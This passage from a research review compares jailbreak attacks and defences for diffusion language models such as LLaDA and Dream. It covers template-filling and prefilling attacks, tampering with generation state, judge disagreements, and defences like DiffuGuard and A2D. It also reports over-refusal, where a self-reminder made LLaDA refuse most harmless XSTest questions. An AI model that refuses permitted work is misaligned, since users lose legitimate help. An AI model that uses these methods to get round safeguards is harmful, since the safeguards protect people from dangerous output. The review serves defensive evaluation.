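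In tests by Singh, a consistency check caught all 50 cases of tampering, while a simpler check that counts masked positions missed most of them. With only 50 cases, the consistency check's true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. The tests also don't show how it would handle smaller changes. Replacing one word in twenty could alter the meaning of a response and stay well within the check's tolerance.

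Decoders that revise their own text complicate both kinds of check. ReMDM deliberately returns committed tokens to the mask, so its count of masked positions can rise when positions the count check would treat as fixed are masked again. LLaDA2.1 replaces words directly, so it can move away from its earlier predictions even without interference. A consistency check designed for decoders that never revise committed tokens would probably raise false alarms on either.

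### A protected record of what the model wrote

In a provenance check, the software records each token the decoder commits, along with its position and the step. Before the next step, it compares the current sequence with the record. Any difference, even one word, means that something other than the decoder has changed the text, so the check doesn't have to judge whether the change is plausible. If the decoder can revise tokens, the software records the revisions too, so they don't cause false alarms.

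The record is only useful if an attacker can't alter it as well. The easiest safeguard is to keep the partial response in the provider's memory and never accept it from outside. If a service has to send the state to a user's device and back, it can attach an authentication code, a short string computed from the state with a secret key. Anyone who changes the state without the key can't produce the matching code. The code should also cover the request and the step number, and the service should accept each code only once. Otherwise, a user could keep returning to an earlier state and continue from it until a harmful response appeared.

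Singh proposes provenance checks for diffusion models but doesn't test any. The cryptography is standard, so the open questions are mostly about design. A service may want to let users supply part of a response, for instance to set its format. It could mark those tokens as the user's in the provenance record and screen them as it does the prompt. But unless developers train the network to use such marks, it would still process the supplied text as if it had generated it.

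A perfect record offers no protection against drift. If the model writes a harmful response by itself, every token in the record is authentic.

### Who controls the sampler

All these checks run in the software around the network, so they protect a response only if whoever runs that software chooses to use them. A provider that hosts a model can keep the partial response on its own machines, read the activations, and refuse to continue from a state that fails a check. Hazimeh and colleagues assume that the defender hosts the model in this way and that the attacker can only send prompts.

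Commercial services differ in what they let users do. When Zhang and colleagues tested Any-Depth Alignment, they could supply 500 harmful tokens as the start of an answer by Claude Sonnet 4, so at least one leading commercial model allowed prefilling. According to Singh, Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model, can stream its intermediate states to users. A service can show these states without letting users change them. But a provider that streams unfinished states can't wait to check the finished response before users read it, so it would need to screen every state it shows. Holding back the response until it is complete is safer and adds little delay. At the 1,009 tokens per second that Liu and colleagues report for Mercury 2, a 128-token response takes about an eighth of a second.

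None of these safeguards can be enforced on a model with open weights. Anyone who downloads LLaDA or Dream also runs the decoder, and can delete a consistency check, ignore a probe or edit the record. The only protection that remains is what training has put into the weights. For example, Jeung and colleagues' A2D trains a model to stop itself with an end-of-sequence signal when unsafe text appears. Even that may not help against someone who controls the sampler, since A2D did worse than no defence when Singh tested it with an editable generation state.

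## How well do the reported gains hold up across studies, and what do they cost?

Many of the gains reported for diffusion models are smaller when other researchers run the tests, and in one case a defence raised the measured attack success rate (ASR). Estimates of how unsafe the same models are without a defence also differ between studies. The drawbacks of the defences range from almost none to the loss of most of a model's ability at arithmetic.

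### One test, very different baselines

LLaDA and Dream are public models, so different teams should get similar results when they run DIJA, the template-filling test, with no defence. The table gives the ASRs they report, in per cent.

| Study | StrongREJECT, LLaDA | StrongREJECT, Dream | HarmBench, LLaDA | HarmBench, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8.63 | 3.83 | 40.50 | 26.50 |
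| Jeung and colleagues | 82.1 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| Lee and colleagues | 89.0 | 42.5 | 86.4 | 46.5 |

Wang and colleagues' result for LLaDA is the outlier. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) gives another HarmBench baseline for LLaDA, 78.7% by HarmBench's own judge and 82.0% by Llama Guard, which is close to the baselines in the other two studies.

Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 8% for DIJA against LLaDA on the JailbreakBench requests, while Lee and colleagues report 85.5% on the same requests. The choice of judge explains little of this gap. When Wang and colleagues had a second classifier and two people reassess LLaDA's responses, the rate rose only to between 12% and 14%.

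Response length doesn't explain it either. Jeung and colleagues chose 512-token responses partly because longer responses tended to raise the ASR in another test. But Lee and colleagues got their 89.0% with 128 tokens, the same length Wang and colleagues used in their prefilling experiment. Decoding order also made little difference, since LLaDA's ASR stayed between 76.9% and 84.4% in all five orders Jeung and colleagues tried.

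The remaining possible explanation is that the teams used different templates or applied them differently. Each request needs a template, and each team has to decide whether the judge reads the supplied text or only what the model added. Wang and colleagues report that under DIJA on JailbreakBench, 95% of LLaDA's safe responses followed the usual "I'm sorry" pattern. A model that only fills gaps in supplied text has little room for an opening apology, so their version of the test may have let LLaDA write a fresh response. The paper doesn't give enough detail about the templates to confirm this.

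Their early-commitment rule, RAEC, lowered LLaDA's ASR on StrongREJECT under DIJA from an already low 8.63% to 6.71%, a relative reduction of 22%. The steering and remasking method of Lee and colleagues lowered it from 89.0% to 70.1%, a relative reduction of 21%. The relative reductions are similar, but RAEC has not been tested in a setup where the attack succeeds about nine times out of ten, so its result doesn't show whether it would work as well there.

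Results on other tests vary as much. For undefended LLaDA under ReNeLLM, Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 0.33% and Jeung and colleagues 56.5%. Under PAIR, the figures are 48% and 77.5%, respectively. Part of the PAIR gap may come from the number of attempts allowed per request, which was up to nine in Wang and colleagues' study and up to fifteen in Jeung and colleagues'. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 48% after nine attempts would become about 66% after fifteen.

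### Two judges, opposite conclusions

The 42.5% that Lee and colleagues report for Dream on StrongREJECT is the average of two very different ratings. Llama Guard 4 rated 80.0% of the responses harmful, while gpt-oss-20b, a general language model following the StrongREJECT instructions, rated 4.9% harmful. The same judges rated 89.1% and 88.9% of LLaDA's responses harmful.

This is probably because the StrongREJECT instructions give high scores only to specific, convincing answers, while Llama Guard doesn't require answers to be specific or convincing. Dream may have filled the templates with useless text on a dangerous subject.

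The average also hides that the two judges gave opposite results on whether the defence helped Dream on this test. With Lee and colleagues' method, Llama Guard's figure for Dream fell from 80.0% to 72.8%, but the other judge's rose from 4.9% to 9.2%. The average fell from 42.5% to 41.0%, which looks like a slight improvement.

### What happened when others tested DiffuGuard

The table compares the average ASRs reported by Li and colleagues, who designed DiffuGuard, with those from Lee and colleagues. The averages cover different tests, so the useful comparison is within each row.

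| Study and requests | LLaDA, no defence | LLaDA, DiffuGuard | Dream, no defence | Dream, DiffuGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, six tests | 47.14 | 31.13 | 34.85 | 7.57 |
| Lee and colleagues, JailbreakBench | 41.4 | 33.5 | 18.5 | 42.2 |
| Lee and colleagues, HarmBench | 50.4 | 39.4 | 21.3 | 43.4 |
| Lee and colleagues, StrongREJECT | 47.5 | 40.8 | 21.0 | 38.0 |

On LLaDA the gains are smaller but still there. On Dream, DiffuGuard roughly doubled the ASR on all three sets of requests.

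Broken text is probably a large part of the explanation. Lee and colleagues counted an output as broken if it was empty, repeated a token more than three times, or contained tokens that were neither English nor numbers. Across their attack tests on Dream, 67.6–96.7% of outputs were broken with DiffuGuard, compared with at most 7.0% without it.

The fixed adversarial prefix gives the clearest example. On the JailbreakBench requests, neither judge found any harmful responses from undefended Dream. With DiffuGuard, 89.0% of the outputs were broken, and the judges rated 28.7% and 42.0% harmful. DiffuGuard's repair can make safe responses broken or harmful because it treats refusals like any other text.

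Some of those outputs may be gibberish that the judges misread. But the definition of "broken" is broad enough to include readable instructions with a few stray characters. Someone would have to read a sample to find out how many were really dangerous.

The two teams also used different settings. Li and colleagues ran Dream for 64 steps at a temperature of 0.5 and don't report a block length. Lee and colleagues used 128 steps, a temperature of 0.2 and blocks of 32 tokens. They say they kept DiffuGuard's default configuration, but the table that should list it is missing from their paper. The original settings for Dream give the random number 70% of the weight at the first step, compared with 30% for LLaDA, so Dream may be more sensitive to changes elsewhere in the decoder.

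*The Tokens Strike Back* supports the idea that DiffuGuard works partly by damaging the text. The paper measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model would be choosing between at each point. High perplexity usually means incoherent text. The figures are for LLaDA under DIJA, and "gen" refers to a second, generation-scope version of the defence.

| | HarmBench judge, ASR (%) | Llama Guard, unsafe (%) | Perplexity of harmful responses |
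|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.7 | 82.0 | 9.34 |
| DiffuGuard (full) | 42.7 | 81.7 | 255 |
| DiffuGuard (gen) | 70.7 | 83.7 | 41.8 |

Full DiffuGuard nearly halved the attack success rate when HarmBench's judge scored the responses, but had no effect when Llama Guard scored them. HarmBench's judge checks whether a response attempts to comply, and scrambled text often won't count as an attempt even if it still contains harmful phrases. The version that kept the text more coherent lost most of the protection.

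*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise reports that DiffuGuard's safety came with "incoherent repetition". The DiffuGuard paper predates these tests.

Gibberish does keep instructions from someone with bad intentions. But a service that can detect the problem well enough to scramble the answer could send a short refusal instead, which takes less compute and tells an innocent user what happened.

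Lee and colleagues also got a different result for the self-reminder, the safety instruction that Li and colleagues combined with DiffuGuard. It raised LLaDA's average ASR on JailbreakBench from 41.4% to 50.7%, mainly because the fixed-prefix attack's ASR rose from 32.7% to 63.7%. But it helped against persuasive rewording, where the ASR fell from 6.2% to 0.2%.

### Over-refusal and lost ability

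Lee and colleagues also measured how each defence affects performance on harmless tasks. The table shows refusal rates on XSTest and accuracy on school arithmetic (GSM8K), both as percentages.

| | LLaDA, refusals | LLaDA, arithmetic | Dream, refusals | Dream, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 11.5 | 82.5 | 32.9 | 33.9 |
| Self-reminder | 84.6 | 80.4 | 51.9 | 33.2 |
| DiffuGuard | 17.6 | 12.7 | 31.7 | 33.9 |
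| Lee and colleagues' method | 13.8 | 73.0 | 23.7 | 31.7 |

The self-reminder made LLaDA refuse most of XSTest's harmless questions. Li and colleagues checked for false alarms with 500 harmless requests written by language models and saw no significant harm, but ordinary requests are much less likely than XSTest's questions to trigger a refusal.

DiffuGuard's effect on arithmetic is hard to explain. It destroyed LLaDA's accuracy but didn't change Dream's, even though Dream produced most of the broken text in the attack tests. Li and colleagues saw LLaDA lose only three points on the same benchmark. Perhaps the repair step ran on arithmetic questions in one setup but not the other. Where it ran, it would have kept any correct numbers from returning to their original positions. Counting how often the step ran in each setup would test this.

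Jeung and colleagues report no refusals on XSTest for A2D. They also tried a harder set, the 70 longest harmless prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark. The table gives the number of these prompts each model answered, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Training added | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 10 |
| A2D | 33 | 38 | 9 |
| Preference training | 31 | 14 | 9 |
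| Refusal training | 18 | 20 | 3 |

With A2D, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, a loss of six prompts out of 70, while LLaDA-1.5 gained six. Changes this small in opposite directions could easily be chance. Ordinary refusal training reduced LLaDA's compliance much more, by 21 prompts. A2D therefore seems to cause less over-refusal than the other training methods, but 70 prompts are too few to show that it causes none. Dream refused or failed to answer six out of seven of these prompts even without a defence.

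A method that stops the model, as A2D does, also needs a different check from one that makes the model write a refusal. A half-finished answer contains no refusal, so a judge that looks only for refusals could count it as compliance. Reporting blank and cut-off answers separately would help.

A2D had little effect on the models' other abilities. Average mathematics scores fell by 0.8 points for LLaDA, 2.1 for LLaDA-1.5 and 1.3 for Dream, while coding scores rose or stayed the same. Plain refusal training lowered Dream's mathematics score by 10.3 points. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone reduced safety, raising LLaDA's ASR on HarmBench's fixed prompts from 14.6% to 44.0%.

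RAEC barely reduced accuracy at its chosen setting, but the result depended on how many positions the rule acted on. Wang and colleagues applied the rule to the first eight positions, and accuracy at sorting news stories was 82.20%, compared with 82.30% without it. Accuracy was 77.10% with a window of four positions and 77.20% with 64. There is no obvious reason for both a narrower and a wider window to lower accuracy by five points, so the result at eight needs repeating on other tasks.

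Scores on ordinary tasks also vary between papers, even without a defence. For LLaDA on GSM8K, Wang and colleagues report 54.66%, Li and colleagues 74.68% and Lee and colleagues 82.5%. The spread probably comes from differences in prompts, response length and decoding settings, which will also affect the safety results. It can't come from differences in safety judges, because GSM8K questions have definite answers.

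### Extra computation

Jeung and colleagues measured the computation needed for one training iteration. A2D took 9.7 trillion arithmetic operations, the same as ordinary fine-tuning, while preference training took 29.0 trillion. A2D adds no computation when the model is in use.

Defences that act during generation add computation to each response. For DiffuGuard, Li and colleagues describe the delay as negligible. *The Tokens Strike Back* found that the average number of network runs per response rose from 91.7 to 137 under DIJA, an increase of 49%, but by only 8% under PAD. The overhead therefore depends on the traffic, and might be very small for a service that sees few attacks. Lee and colleagues' single check added 19.5% under DIJA. Both overheads are small compared with that of InferenceGuard, which took more than 30 times as long as ordinary decoding.

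### What a sound test would report

A test that always starts from a blank response can't show whether a model stays safe throughout generation. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* does better by reporting ASR at several depths of contamination, and Wang and colleagues vary both the step and the position of a committed phrase. For left-to-right models, the tests of Any-Depth Alignment similarly use harmful openings of up to hundreds of tokens. This kind of test exposed MOSA's weakness in contaminated states.

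These tests need a harmless counterpart. A researcher could prefill part of a response with a harmless answer and see whether the model completes it properly. Without this check, a model that stops or apologises whenever its response is prefilled would get an excellent score.

Attackers who know how a defence works are harder to resist. Jeung and colleagues told the model not to end its response, which targets A2D's stop signal, and the BarrierSteer paper tested prompts optimised against the defended model. PAIR adapts to the model's replies, but Wang and colleagues gave it at most nine attempts and no instructions about RAEC's rule. Even a test with a well-informed attacker covers only the kind of access the attacker is given. A2D resisted prompts aimed at its stop signal, but in Singh's test it did not resist direct edits to the generation state.

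Studies now fairly often use more than one judge. Yamabe and Sakuma used phrase-matching, a guard model and GPT-4o, while Wang and colleagues added human raters. Studies should report each judge's scores separately, since an average can hide a large disagreement, as it did for Dream, where the judges differed by 75 points. When two judges differ that much, people should read the responses.

Tests on harmless prompts should include both borderline requests and ordinary work. Jeung et al. and Lee et al. used both kinds. Wang et al. tested arithmetic and news stories, where a forced "sorry" is unlikely to appear.

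Few studies deal well with harm in text that the user has already seen. Wang and colleagues told their human raters to count a response as unsafe if it began with a refusal and then gave harmful instructions. Yuan and colleagues did much the same when they rescored left-to-right models more strictly. A streaming service also needs to know how many harmful tokens were released before the system stepped in. For template tests, a study should also say which words the tester supplied and which the model wrote, because Llama Guard might flag a harmful template even if the model left every gap blank.

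Lee and colleagues ran each experiment three times. For undefended LLaDA-1.5 under DIJA on JailbreakBench, the attack success rate (ASR) measured by one judge had a standard deviation of 26.2 points across runs. Their defence lowered the average ASR in that test from 74.2% to 71.9%, a change too small to distinguish from chance with three runs that vary this much. Even if the runs didn't vary, testing on 100 requests would leave a margin of error of about ten points either way when the ASR is near 50%.

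### Small open models

The diffusion results come mostly from LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, Dream and MMaDA, all open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of the five main studies compared here tested the much larger LLaDA2.0.

Size is probably not the only thing that affects a model's safety. MMaDA is the same size as LLaDA, but Yamabe and Sakuma found that it complied with far more plain harmful requests. Li and colleagues suspect that MMaDA's heavy training in long reasoning weakened its safety, and that Dream inherited some of its caution from Qwen2.5, the left-to-right model it started from. If so, a larger model's safety will depend a good deal on what it was trained to do and which model it was built from.

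Commercial services can also add safeguards outside the model, so tests of an 8-billion-parameter model without them may overstate the risk from such a service. The tests may also understate the risk, because a more capable model can give more useful instructions when it does fail.
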